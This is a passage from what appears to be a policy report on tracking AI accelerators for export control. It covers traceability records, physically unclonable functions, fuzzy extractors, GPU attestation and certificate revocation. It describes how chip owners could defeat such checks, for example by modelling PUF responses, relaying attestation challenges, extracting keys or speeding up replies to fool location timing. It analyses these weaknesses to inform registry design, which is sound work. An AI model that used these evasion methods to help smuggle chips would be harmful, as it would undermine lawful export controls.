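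Cloud companies, the largest lawful buyers of accelerators, may want die-level records for commercial reasons that also suit a registry. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that data-centre operators such as Meta and Amazon are willing to pay for traceable chips because of silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong answer and reports no error. An operator that finds one such chip wants to know which others came from the same part of the production line.

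A central database is much less popular. In its comments on a draft NIST framework, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) argued that a traceability system should hold only links between a part and the company that has its data, and that the data's owner should decide who can see it. The association was especially worried that someone could use bulk queries to map a company's sales, suppliers and customers. It also complained that the draft left out distributors and companies that design chips without making them. These omissions are serious for accelerators, because Nvidia designs chips without making them and smugglers exploit distributors.

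NIST published the final framework in September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues) describes a chain of records, one for each event in a part's life, such as manufacture or shipment. A cryptographic link connects each record to the ones before it, so a later change to an old record would be detectable. Companies keep their own records, with no central repository, and disclose only what a customer needs. NIST said in its announcement that the accompanying software was still under review.

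This design suits a buyer who has a part and wants its history, but it suits an export investigator less well because the investigator often doesn't have the part. To find missing chips, BIS would need to ask which accelerators sold to a certain company have no recent record, which is the kind of bulk query the association wants to limit. Somebody would also have to compare owners' records to spot two who claim the same chip. The industry's objection is reasonable for the billions of ordinary chips sold each year, many of which are of little interest to any government. It is weaker for a few accelerator models that already need export licences and whose sellers already give BIS some information about their customers.

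### What a registry could reuse, and where the trail stops

A registry could take its first entries from the factory records that E142 standardises. These cover failed dies as well as good ones, which helps with scrap that reappears on the market, provided somebody also records that the failed dies were destroyed. The next entry could come from a server maker that already runs a T23-style check, reading the ID of every arriving accelerator and comparing it with the shipping list. It could send the registry a copy of the result. NIST's linked event records offer a format for passing entries between companies that use different software.

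Records become much sparser after a server leaves its maker. T23 tracks a device only until it is in the finished system, so it doesn't cover that system's sale. Most distributors would trust the server maker's list of what is inside rather than unpack and start each server to read its chips, but the list may no longer be accurate if someone has opened the crate and swapped the contents.

Chips sold through brokers and second-hand dealers are harder to trace, because existing traceability depends on buyers wanting it. An airline or carmaker is the victim when it receives a counterfeit, so it demands records from its supplier, which demands them from its own supplier, and so on back to the foundry. The last buyer of a smuggled accelerator usually knows roughly what it has bought and has good reason not to ask for records. Purchase orders can require suppliers to provide a chip's history, but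 they don't let the manufacturer follow the chip through several later sales.

Rules for lawful buyers could close part of this gap. DoD contractors must avoid parts from unknown sources when better ones are available. If cloud companies and government agencies similarly refused second-hand accelerators without a complete record, brokers who wanted to sell to them would have to keep the record going. Chips without records would lose value in that market, but they would keep their value for the buyers that export controls target, those in China who cannot get enough chips legally.

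## Physically unclonable functions: identity from manufacturing variation

A manufacturer can burn the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity into fuses, as with an ECID, but where software cannot read it. Alternatively, the chip can derive the key from irregularities in its own silicon using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that even the manufacturer cannot control or copy. Every chip of a given model has the same PUF circuit, but each produces a different output.

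### Why memory cells start as 0 or 1

One common kind of PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside most processors. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, small circuits that each output the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair stays in one of two states, 0 or 1, while it has power.

When the power comes on, the cell has no stored value and both inverters start to switch on at the same time. The faster one forces the other into the opposite state. Their speeds depend on their transistors' threshold voltages, the voltages at which the transistors begin to conduct. The two inverters have the same design, but manufacturing leaves their thresholds slightly different.

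If a cell's transistor thresholds differ a lot, the cell starts with the same value every time, but if they are close, electrical noise can tip it either way. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes 300 readings of 120,000 cells, in which 72 to 78 percent of the cells in each block never changed. Because the thresholds vary at random from cell to cell, a few thousand cells are enough to give each chip its own pattern.

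Engineers judge a PUF by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two of five positions, a distance of two, or 40 percent. The within-chip distance, between two readings of the same chip, should be close to zero. The between-chip distance, between readings of two different chips, should be close to 50 percent, because two random bits differ half the time.

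Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, tested the memory of 16 Arduino boards, cheap computers popular with hobbyists. All four researchers worked for Intrinsic-ID, a company that sells PUF technology. The within-chip distance averaged 2.49 percent and the between-chip distance 46.8 percent. The between-chip distance falls short of 50 percent because 62.7 percent of the cells started as 1, and two independent cells that each start as 1 with that probability differ 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 46.8 percent of the time.

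Purpose-built circuits can come closer to the ideal. Su, Holleman and Otis (2007), in *A 1.6pJ/bit 96% Stable Chip-ID Generating Circuit using Process Variations*, produced a 128-bit identifier from cells similar to SRAM. Identifiers from 19 chips differed from one another in about 64 bits on average, although 3 to 4 percent of the bits were unstable. *A Self-Regulated and Reconfigurable CMOS Physically Unclonable Function Featuring Zero-Overhead Stabilization* (2021) reports a design with a between-chip distance of 49.98 percent across ten chips and a within-chip distance of 0.47 percent, which stabilisation cut to 0.049 percent.

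Readings become noisier as a chip gets hotter or colder than it was at the first reading, and this difference matters more than the temperature itself. In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) recorded reference patterns at 25 °C for 14 chips of each of two closely related microcontroller models. Later readings at the same temperature differed from the reference by an average of 3.9 percent for one model and 4.2 percent for the other. At 50 °C the averages were 5.4 and 7.7 percent, and the worst reading differed by 11.4 percent. Both models came from the same product family and the same 90-nanometre process, so an accelerator designer would have to measure the noise on the actual chip rather than infer it from a related one.

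### From a noisy pattern to an exact key

A cryptographic key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to turn its noisy pattern into exactly the same key at every start. A fuzzy extractor does this. *Fuzzy Extractors*, the paper that introduced the method, includes a technique known as the code-offset construction. A simplified version for one bit of the key begins with enrolment, which happens once, normally in the factory:

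1. The chip powers up and reads seven cells, for example 1011001.
2. It picks a random key bit, for example 1, and repeats it seven times: 1111111.
3. It writes 0 wherever the two strings agree and 1 wherever they differ, which gives 0100110. This string is the helper data, and the chip keeps it in permanent memory.
4. It erases the cell reading and the key bit.

At each later start, the chip recovers the key bit:

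1. It reads the same cells again. One has flipped, so the reading is 1011011.
2. It inverts every position where the helper data has a 1, which gives 1111101.
3. It takes the majority value, 1, as the key bit.

The helper data does not need to be secret if the cells are truly random. Someone who reads the helper data 0100110 cannot tell whether the key bit was 1 and the cells were 1011001, or the key bit was 0 and the cells were 0100110.

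The amount of repetition depends on the noise. Suppose that a designer wants a 256-bit key and that each cell has a 10 percent chance of reading differently from its value at enrolment, near the worst reading in Zeinzinger's experiment. With seven copies, the majority is wrong if four or more cells flip:

P(wrong bit) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7−i), for i = 4 to 7, which is about 0.0027

The key is right only if all 256 bits are right. The probability of that is 0.9973 to the power of 256, or about 0.5, so the chip would fail to recover its key at about half of all starts. With 15 copies of each bit, a bit is wrong only if eight or more of its cells flip, which happens to about 0.0034 percent of the key's bits. The chip then fails to recover its key at about 0.9 percent of starts, but it needs 15 × 256 = 3,840 cells.

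If an operator started 1,000 accelerators with this design, about nine would be unable to prove their identity. Restarting would fix most of them if the noise were independent from one start to the next, but a chip with unusually many unstable cells could fail repeatedly. At a 5 percent error rate, the same design fails only about once in 20,000 starts. It needs only 3,840 cells, or 480 bytes of memory.

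Repetition also reduces secrecy. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves that when a code expands k bits into n, the helper data can leak up to n − k bits of the pattern's randomness. Fifteen-fold repetition can therefore leak up to 14 of every 15 bits, and the remaining bit is enough for one bit of the key if the cells are perfectly random.

Real cells aren't perfectly random. Wang and colleagues estimated that each cell on their boards held only about 0.65 bits of randomness, so 15 cells hold fewer than ten bits, and the proof no longer guarantees any secrecy. If cells start as 1 more often than 0, a block of helper data with mostly 1s probably hides a key bit of 0. On these boards, where cells started as 1 62.7 percent of the time, an attacker who guessed this way would be right about 85 percent of the time for each bit. Designers therefore have to remove the bias before making the helper data. According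 to Wang and colleagues, existing methods can handle a split as uneven as 75 to 25, and existing codes can correct error rates of up to 25 percent.

### Weak and strong PUFs

An SRAM PUF is a weak PUF, meaning it has one or a few fixed outputs, which stay inside the chip and are used to derive a key. A strong PUF accepts an enormous number of inputs, called challenges, and gives a different response to each. The terms do not imply that strong PUFs are more secure.

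Strong PUFs were supposed to let cheap devices prove their identity without any stored key or cryptographic circuits. The manufacturer would record some challenge-response pairs for each chip before selling it. Later, a checker would send the chip one of the recorded challenges, check that the response matched the record, allowing for a little noise, and never use that pair again.

The standard example, the arbiter PUF, sends two electrical signals through a chain of, say, 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths. Manufacturing differences make some paths slightly slower than others, and the response is 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. A 64-stage chain has 2^64 possible challenges.

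Despite all those challenges, the circuit is simple to imitate. The final gap between the signals is a sum of 65 numbers, which describe the delays in that chip, and the challenge only determines which numbers count as positive and which as negative. Anyone with enough pairs can estimate the 65 numbers and predict every other response. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, found that the number of pairs needed for a PUF with k stages and a prediction error rate of ε is roughly:

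N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1) / ε

For 64 stages and a 5 percent error rate, the formula gives 650 challenge-response pairs. The attack needed 640 and took a hundredth of a second. A model with a 5 percent error rate is accurate enough to impersonate the chip, because a real arbiter PUF changes about 5 percent of its own responses when the temperature and voltage vary.

Designers responded by putting several arbiter PUFs on one chip and combining their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This made the attacks much harder until Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, sent each challenge several times and noted which responses were unstable. An unstable response means that the race was nearly a tie in at least one of the arbiter PUFs. This let him model them one at a time, so the number of challenge-response pairs needed grew roughly linearly with the number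 of arbiters instead of exponentially.

| Target | Attack | Pairs used | Correct predictions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| One arbiter, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| Four arbiters, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 12,000 | 99% | 3 min 42 s |
| Six arbiters, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
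| 16 arbiters, 128 stages | Becker | 500,000 | 91% | 30.5 hours |
| 32 arbiters, 128 stages | Becker | 2 million | 84% | 60 hours |

These figures come from simulated PUFs, but Rührmair and colleagues got very similar results for arbiter PUFs and smaller XOR designs on real chips. The 32-arbiter design was already close to useless for its owner, because the noise in its parts adds up and repeated readings gave the same answer only 64 percent of the time.

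Becker also attacked commercial radio tags containing a PUF, a type that suppliers promote for protecting medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. Each tag combined four outputs of one arbiter PUF. He read 1,024 response bits from a tag in 172 milliseconds and built a model of it on a laptop in about 40 seconds. The model predicted 85.8 percent of responses correctly, close to the 87.5 percent rate at which genuine tags repeated their own responses. He loaded a model onto a programmable card that cost less than $25, and the supplier's software accepted the card as a genuine tag.

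Newer designs have also been subject to modelling attacks. The designers of the Interpose PUF had implied that it was about as hard to model as a much larger XOR design, but *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) refuted this. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* then describes attacks on several such designs using a tenth of the challenge-response pairs that earlier attacks needed. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) still treats modelling as a central threat to strong PUFs, and recommends that researchers report how many pairs an attack needs as well as its accuracy.

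A chip registry is vulnerable to attacks that need many challenge-response pairs, because the person most likely to want a fake accelerator is the owner of the real one, who can query it for as long as they like. Becker's equipment collected more than 5,000 response bits per second.

Modelling attacks mostly do not apply to an SRAM PUF, which has too few outputs to model and does not reveal them. However, malware may be able to read the pattern, and an attacker with laboratory equipment can probe the memory's output as the chip reads it. Rührmair and colleagues also mention reports that researchers have physically cloned certain weak PUFs.

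### PUFs in GPUs

Accelerators contain a lot of SRAM, so every one has the physical basis for a PUF, but whether software can access it depends on the vendor. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) looked for usable patterns in ordinary computers. It found none on an AMD processor, because the chip cleared its registers and cache before even the earliest start-up code could read them.

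They had more luck with Nvidia's GTX 295, a graphics card with two GPUs. Just after each GPU was switched on, a short program read 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes of one type of its memory. They repeated this on 17 devices. Readings of the same GPU differed by about 5 percent and readings of different GPUs by 40 to 60 percent, so the GPUs were easy to tell apart.

The method stopped working when a newer version of Nvidia's driver cleared much of the memory before it could be read, and Van Aubel and colleagues got nothing from a newer Nvidia card. Nvidia presumably did this for privacy, since a program that can read leftover memory may also find the previous user's data. Van Aubel and colleagues also warned that anyone with full control of the machine could read the pattern and impersonate the GPU. A data-centre operator suspected of smuggling would have that control. They recommended that the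 pattern never leave the chip, which would require the vendor to build in the circuitry to turn it into a key.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method that needs no new hardware and no access to uncleared memory. A program makes the many processing units inside a GPU race to increment a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which depends partly on small physical differences between GPUs. A random number, the seed, determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer or registry would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, a server would send the GPU one of those seeds, check the fingerprint it returns, and time the reply to check the GPU's location.

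Researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200s through a rental service, running two seeds ten times on each GPU. When they used eight of the runs as the record and matched the others against it, they identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at 98.5 percent.

Picking the right GPU out of 24 is a small test. A registry operator would usually have the easier task of checking whether a reply matches the one GPU it is supposed to come from. However, a company with thousands of H200s could search them for the one that best imitates a GPU it had sold. Tee and Happel say their method needs testing on more GPUs, at different temperatures, and after transport and power cycles.

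Security is the bigger unknown, because a fingerprint that changes with the seed works much like a strong PUF. At 2.9 seconds per run, an owner could collect nearly 30,000 seed-fingerprint pairs a day and train a model to imitate the chip. This may be much harder than imitating an arbiter PUF, because the race inside a GPU is far more complicated, but confirming that would take adversarial testing, which Tee and Happel list as future work.

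The running time also weakens the location check. If the owner could make the program run 1 percent faster, for example by overclocking, they would gain 29 milliseconds. That is enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back, so the GPU could be in another country and still reply on time.

Other work on accelerators is further from use in data centres. Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025) showed in the laboratory that an experimental chip that computes with light can also serve as a PUF (*Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*).

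### A PUF or a fused key

NXP and Microsemi have sold chips that use an SRAM PUF to store keys, so an accelerator maker could choose between an SRAM PUF and a key in fuses. The choice affects a registry in several ways.

The main argument for a PUF is that it better protects a key while the chip is off. A fused key is always present in the silicon, so an attacker can open a switched-off chip and look for it. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) argues that a PUF's output is harder to extract because it exists only while the chip is running. This helps most against a thief who has a chip from a warehouse but cannot run it. An operator who owns the chip can attack it while it is running, so a PUF makes extraction harder but not impossible. Tee and Happel propose fingerprints because they expect attackers with ion beams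 and laser microscopes to be able to extract on-chip keys, and their argument makes no exception for a PUF-derived key once the chip has loaded it.

Ageing is a point in favour of fuses over SRAM-based identities, because SRAM cells start up less predictably as they age. A transistor's threshold voltage rises slowly while it is switched on. In an SRAM cell, the transistor that is on after start-up is the one that began with the lower threshold, so the difference between the two shrinks. Wang and colleagues switched their boards on and off for two years, taking about 175 million readings, and the within-chip distance rose from 2.49 to 2.97 percent, more slowly in the second year. Earlier tests that simulated ageing with heat and high voltage had shown a rise from 5.3 to 7.2 percent.

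Error correction can handle both results, but they came from simple microcontroller boards at room temperature. An accelerator that runs hot around the clock for five years would face harsher conditions. Designers can reduce the effect by overwriting the cells right after reading them, which also removes the pattern from memory.

If a PUF did fail, the operator would ask to enrol the chip again. A dishonest operator could make the same request for a replacement chip while sending the original elsewhere, so the registry would need to send an inspector or treat the original as missing.

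Enrolling a PUF and burning in a key are closer in cost than they seem. Su and colleagues point out that writing an identifier into a chip from outside adds expense, and Wang and colleagues argue that burning in keys will not scale to the billions of small devices that connect to the internet. Neither point matters much for accelerators, which are expensive and which the maker already tests one by one. A PUF also needs a factory step to create the helper data and permanent storage, possibly more fuses, to hold it. In the worked example, the helper data takes up 3,840 bits, compared with 256 for the key itself. A PUF's main advantage at the factory is that no outside machine ever has to handle the secret, but a chip that generates its own key and burns it into its fuses has the same advantage.

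An SRAM PUF can be read only just after the memory powers on, and an ordinary reset may not cut its power. A registry can work within this limit because the chip can derive its key once at start-up and use it to answer any number of later challenges. The remote check looks the same to the verifier however the chip got its key.

Both kinds of key prove only that the chip replying now is the one that enrolled. Someone could enrol a $5 microcontroller with an excellent PUF and claim it was an H200. To rule that out, the manufacturer has to sign a certificate tying the key to a particular accelerator during production. Other records have to show who owns it.

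## Device keys, certificates and revocation

A chip's secret key, or device key, has a matching public key that can be shared with anyone. The chip uses the secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A certificate is a short file, signed by an authority, stating that a public key belongs to a particular device. Together, the signature and certificate show that a particular chip's key is present now.

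### A new number every time

Suppose that a registry wants to check on an H200 in Johor. The exchange, which engineers call challenge-response, goes like this:

1. The registry's server picks a random number (a nonce) and sends it to the data centre.
2. The operator's software hands the nonce to the GPU.
3. The GPU puts the nonce into a short report about itself and signs the report with its secret key.
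4. The operator's software sends back the report, the signature and the GPU's certificates.
5. The server checks that the report contains the right nonce and that the signature fits the public key in the certificate.
6. The server checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and has not revoked it, which means publicly withdrawing it.

The signed report is an attestation, a statement by a device about its identity and state. Because each check uses a new nonce, an operator cannot pass by resending a saved reply. In Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) asks for nonces of at least 128 bits, which is long enough that a server is very unlikely to pick the same one twice by chance.

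A toy example shows how a server can check a secret it never sees. It uses Schnorr's scheme, a relative of the elliptic-curve signatures in Nvidia's GPUs, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The chip's secret key is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

1. The chip picks a one-time random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The server sends a random challenge, 3.
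3. The chip computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the exponent can wrap around at 11.)
4. The server checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³. Both leave 16, so the reply is valid.

Someone who recorded this exchange cannot reuse it. If the next challenge is 8, the server compares 2⁴, which is 16, with the remainder of 9 × 13⁸, which is 18, and rejects the reply because they differ. A forger would need to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13. That takes a few seconds with these numbers, but no existing computer can do it with numbers as large as those in real keys.

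The chip also needs a good source of random numbers. If it reused the random number 5 for the second challenge, it would reply with 6, and an eavesdropper could subtract one reply from the other and solve for the secret key.

### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a device holding the secret key was switched on and reachable after the server sent the nonce. If the key has never left the chip, that device is the chip.

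The reply does not prove where the chip is. An operator in Johor who has sold half of its GPUs to a buyer in Shenzhen can forward each nonce to the buyer over the internet and pass back the genuine reply. This requires the buyer's help for as long as the checks continue, which is more trouble than resending a file, but the operator could make that help a condition of the sale. Forwarding also adds delay, so the location checks in IAPS's proposal time the reply.

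The reply also does not prove who owns the chip, because the manufacturer makes the certificate before it knows who the buyer will be. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the company's checking software reports about a GPU that passes, including its model, driver and firmware versions, certificate status and whether its debugging features are off. The list has no field for an owner, address or country.

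Replies put only a lower limit on the number of chips. If 600 different GPUs answer, at least 600 exist and somebody can reach them all. They may be in several buildings, and the operator may have another 400 switched off. A missing reply is just as hard to interpret, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, in a repair shop or still in its crate.

### Nvidia's chain of certificates

Nvidia built attestation for cloud customers who do not want to trust their cloud company and want proof that a GPU is genuine before they send it anything. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, the GPU works with a protected area of the server's processor and encrypts the data passing between them, so the machine's operator cannot read it. Nvidia's release notes list the H100, H200 and B200 among the supported models, along with the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The chips that would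 matter most to a registry therefore already have device keys.

According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key and destroys every copy of the secret one during manufacturing. Anyone who has the chip's PDI can look up the matching certificate. A registry that stored PDIs could therefore fetch the certificates itself instead of relying on the operator.

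*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how the H100's checking software follows the certificate chain from the chip up to Nvidia's root authority.

| Certificate | Where the software gets it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU's identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | The driver | Nvidia's authority for the model |
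| Model | The driver | Nvidia's root authority |
| Root | The driver, but the software substitutes its own copy | The root authority itself |

The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy because an operator who had tampered with the driver could otherwise supply a false root and a false certificate chain below it.

The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key rather than directly with its identity key. It computes the attestation key from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip), so changing the firmware changes the key. The report holds 64 records, each with a digest of some part of the firmware or configuration, and the checking software compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

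Customers can run these checks themselves or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. The service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same GPU. Nertney notes that this works only if both requests reach the same server instance, because each instance keeps its own list.

The attestation software requests the status of every certificate in the chain from Nvidia. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists three possible statuses: good, revoked and unknown. Its sample response is valid for one day, so someone could reuse a "good" response for a few hours after Nvidia had revoked the certificate. Including a nonce in the query can prevent this, but Nvidia's sample query has none. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which lets isolated data centres keep local copies of the status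 data, but they then rely on older information.

The service gives Nvidia something close to a registry of its own. Nvidia states in the privacy notice of its *Introduction* to the service that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to run, secure or debug the service. An IP address gives a GPU's rough location, but only if the GPU's user chooses the service and the request comes directly from the data centre. When customers use Intel's service, which forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia, Nvidia presumably sees Intel's address.

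Most GPUs today would not give a registry an attestation report. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who cannot retrieve a report to make sure that confidential mode is on. Turning it on requires a reset, and Nertney says the encrypted link between processor and GPU runs at about 4 gigabytes per second, which slows work that moves a lot of data. An operator could turn the mode on only for a monthly check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that people who rent GPUs often cannot run the check. A registry would therefore need the cooperation of whoever controls the server.

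### Intel, AMD and an open design

Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their server processors. Intel burns a secret into each processor and keeps a copy. The processor combines the secret with its current security version to produce a certification key, which certifies the key that signs attestations. After Intel fixes a flaw, the updated processor computes a new certification key. Intel can compute the matching public key from its copy of the secret and publish a certificate for it without contacting the processor.

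AMD's per-chip key also depends on the firmware version, and AMD provides the certificate for each version on request, which suggests that it too keeps secret material for each chip. Cloud companies can instead use a key that AMD issues to them. That key shows which company runs the processor but not which processor it is, so it would not help a registry. An older Intel scheme would not help either, because it used anonymous attestation, whose signatures prove that a genuine Intel chip is replying without showing which one.

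A thief who copied Intel's store of processor secrets could imitate any processor in it. Nobody can steal Nvidia's copies of its chips' secrets if the company has destroyed them, but customers have only its word for that, and a copy made in the factory beforehand would still work.

Caliptra is a small security block with public source code that chipmakers can build into their own dies. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. Like Nvidia's GPUs, Caliptra derives its identity from a secret in fuses. After delivery, the owner can add their own randomness, which the block uses to compute another key that nobody at the factory could have known.

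An open design would matter most for a treaty registry, because Chinese engineers could read the code that identifies American chips and vice versa. Both sides would still have to check that the actual chips match the published code, which is much harder than reading it.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A device key is safest if the chip generates it, with a PUF or otherwise, because the factory then never has a copy. If a machine at the test plant generates the key instead, everyone who relies on the key has to trust the plant to erase its copy. Nertney mentions destroying copies of the H100's keys, which implies that Nvidia generates them outside the chip.

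In the next step, endorsement, the manufacturer signs the certificate. A dishonest employee would attack this step, because an authority will sign whatever public key it receives. Someone who submitted a microcontroller's public key would get a genuine certificate for a GPU that does not exist. The test plant should therefore read the public key directly from a die that has just passed its tests, and issue one certificate per good die. The plant could detect extra certificates by comparing their number with the dies recorded in its existing wafer maps.

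Nvidia (2026) describes separate provisioning authorities, all under one root, for each facility that manufactures the switch trays connecting its GPUs. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such authorities for a single newer switch tray. If someone stole one authority's signing key, Nvidia could revoke that authority without affecting devices certified by the other three.

A chip has to keep its identity when it is sold, but the seller should no longer have access rights. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, uses separate identifiers for these purposes. The manufacturer installs an initial device identifier (IDevID), which is meant to last as long as the device. Each owner can add local identifiers (LDevIDs), for example to admit the device to the owner's network, and remove them before selling it. A registry should use the IDevID, because an owner who could replace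 the registered identity could make a used chip look new.

Nvidia's support for customers' own certificates varies by product. On the ConnectX-9 network adapter, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory's certificates occupy one slot and customers can put their own in others. For the external security chips in its systems, Nvidia supports only certificates that lead back to its own root. A national registry that wanted to issue its own certificates for those chips would have to keep them in its own database.

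Local certificates can also stop working without anyone revoking them. The Open Compute Project describes a tenant who leases a device and issues a certificate for a key that depends on the owner's settings and on part of the firmware. If either changes, the device computes a different key, which the certificate no longer matches. The group calls this deactivation. A registry should not treat it as evidence of tampering, because an ordinary firmware update can cause it.

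A key's useful life ends early if somebody extracts it. In 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and AMD said it planned no fix. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's threat model for GPUs also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and they think opening a modern GPU package would probably destroy it.

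This position is reasonable if the customer is worried about a rogue administrator at a cloud company. It is less reassuring for a registry, because the person with a motive to cheat owns the building where the chips are kept. A $30,000 chip also justifies more effort than most targets, although an owner who wants to hide the sale of 1,000 GPUs needs 1,000 keys. The registry could look for copies by challenging the same key through two routes at once. If replies arrive from Johor and Shenzhen at nearly the same time, either the key has been copied or one site is relaying challenges to the other.

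At the end of a chip's life, its owner should destroy it and report its identifier, so that the registry can flag any later reply signed with that chip's key. Expiry dates are a poor substitute because a legitimate chip may work for longer than its maker expected. IEEE 802.1AR therefore recommends that initial identifiers have no practical expiry date.

### Reasons for revoking a certificate

A stolen key and a smuggled chip are both reasons to stop accepting a chip at face value, but they call for different responses.

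| What happened | Who can establish it | What a later valid reply means |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key | The vendor or security researchers | Very little, because anyone with a copy could have sent it |
| Someone diverted the chip | Export investigators | The chip is running, and the reply may help to find it |
| The owner scrapped the chip | The owner, with proof of destruction | Somebody rescued the chip or kept its key |
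| Someone compromised the authority | The authority or its auditors | Nothing, until a sound authority certifies the key again |

If Nvidia put all of these on one list and marked each entry only as "revoked", a data centre that received a revoked GPU could not tell whether the GPU was stolen or a factory certificate authority had been careless two years earlier. Verifiers would discard replies from diverted chips, although those chips' keys still work and their replies would be useful to investigators. Smugglers would also benefit, because anyone can query Nvidia's status service. A broker with a warehouse of GPUs could look up each one and learn which of them the authorities had noticed.

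The standard certificate format lets an issuer give a reason for revoking a certificate. Nvidia's results include a field for the reason, and a warning if it is a "hold", a temporary suspension that might suit a chip under investigation. But reason codes help only if verifiers read them, and many programs check only whether the status is "good".

The decisions also belong to different people. Nvidia can settle by itself the technical question of whether a key has leaked, but whether an Indian company broke the terms of an export licence is a legal question, and the company may want to appeal. It would be better for the vendor's list to cover only keys and authorities, and for the registry to record the status of chips separately, with its own rules on who can read it. A second-hand buyer would then check both the list and the registry.

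### A revoked chip still works

Revoking a certificate changes an entry in Nvidia's database but changes nothing inside the chip. When the status check finds a revoked certificate, Nvidia's troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement, but the user can ignore this advice. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the checking software reports its result and the user then chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state.

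*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter sequence, in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation chain validates. But this sequence applies only in confidential mode. A company in Shenzhen that trains its own models on smuggled GPUs in its own building doesn't need that mode and can leave it off.

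Revoking a chip's certificate affects its user only if the user needs something that requires a valid certificate. Nvidia's instructions for running confidential workloads describe one such arrangement. The customer encrypts a program or its data, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only to a machine that passes attestation. A hospital using this system would not send its records to a revoked GPU. An AI company could protect its model weights in the same way, so that a smuggled GPU with a revoked certificate could not run them. The GPU's buyer could still run openly available models or its own.

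To stop a chip completely, its designers would have to make it need permission for ordinary computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid licence. Revocation would then mean refusing to renew the licence. A smuggled chip would stop when its last licence ran out, without having to receive a message.

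*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar. A secure processor would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with each accelerator and block the accelerator unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. If every chip can use the same update, though, a smuggler can install it too. The update would also need to contain a list of diverted chips, so that each secure processor could look for its own identifier. Even a list of all 450,000 chips in the high estimate of smuggling that Feldgoise cited would take up only 3.6 megabytes, at 8 bytes per chip.

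The objection to such a mechanism is that whoever controls it can also switch off lawful data centres. Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to sign each update and might let owners revert to a permanent set of minimal rules. Letting owners revert conflicts with revocation, because a diverted chip could revert too, unless the minimal rules included the revocation list.

Mistakes and outages would matter as much as abuse. Intel warns that its combined service issues no result if Nvidia's is unavailable. For a bank, that means a delayed job, but with short licences a long outage could stop every accelerator due for renewal. Three-month licences allow time for repairs but also give a smuggler up to three months of computing. Petrie and colleagues were themselves unsure how secure such chips could be, and a design that needs new hardware would not affect GPUs already smuggled.

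### When the authority itself fails

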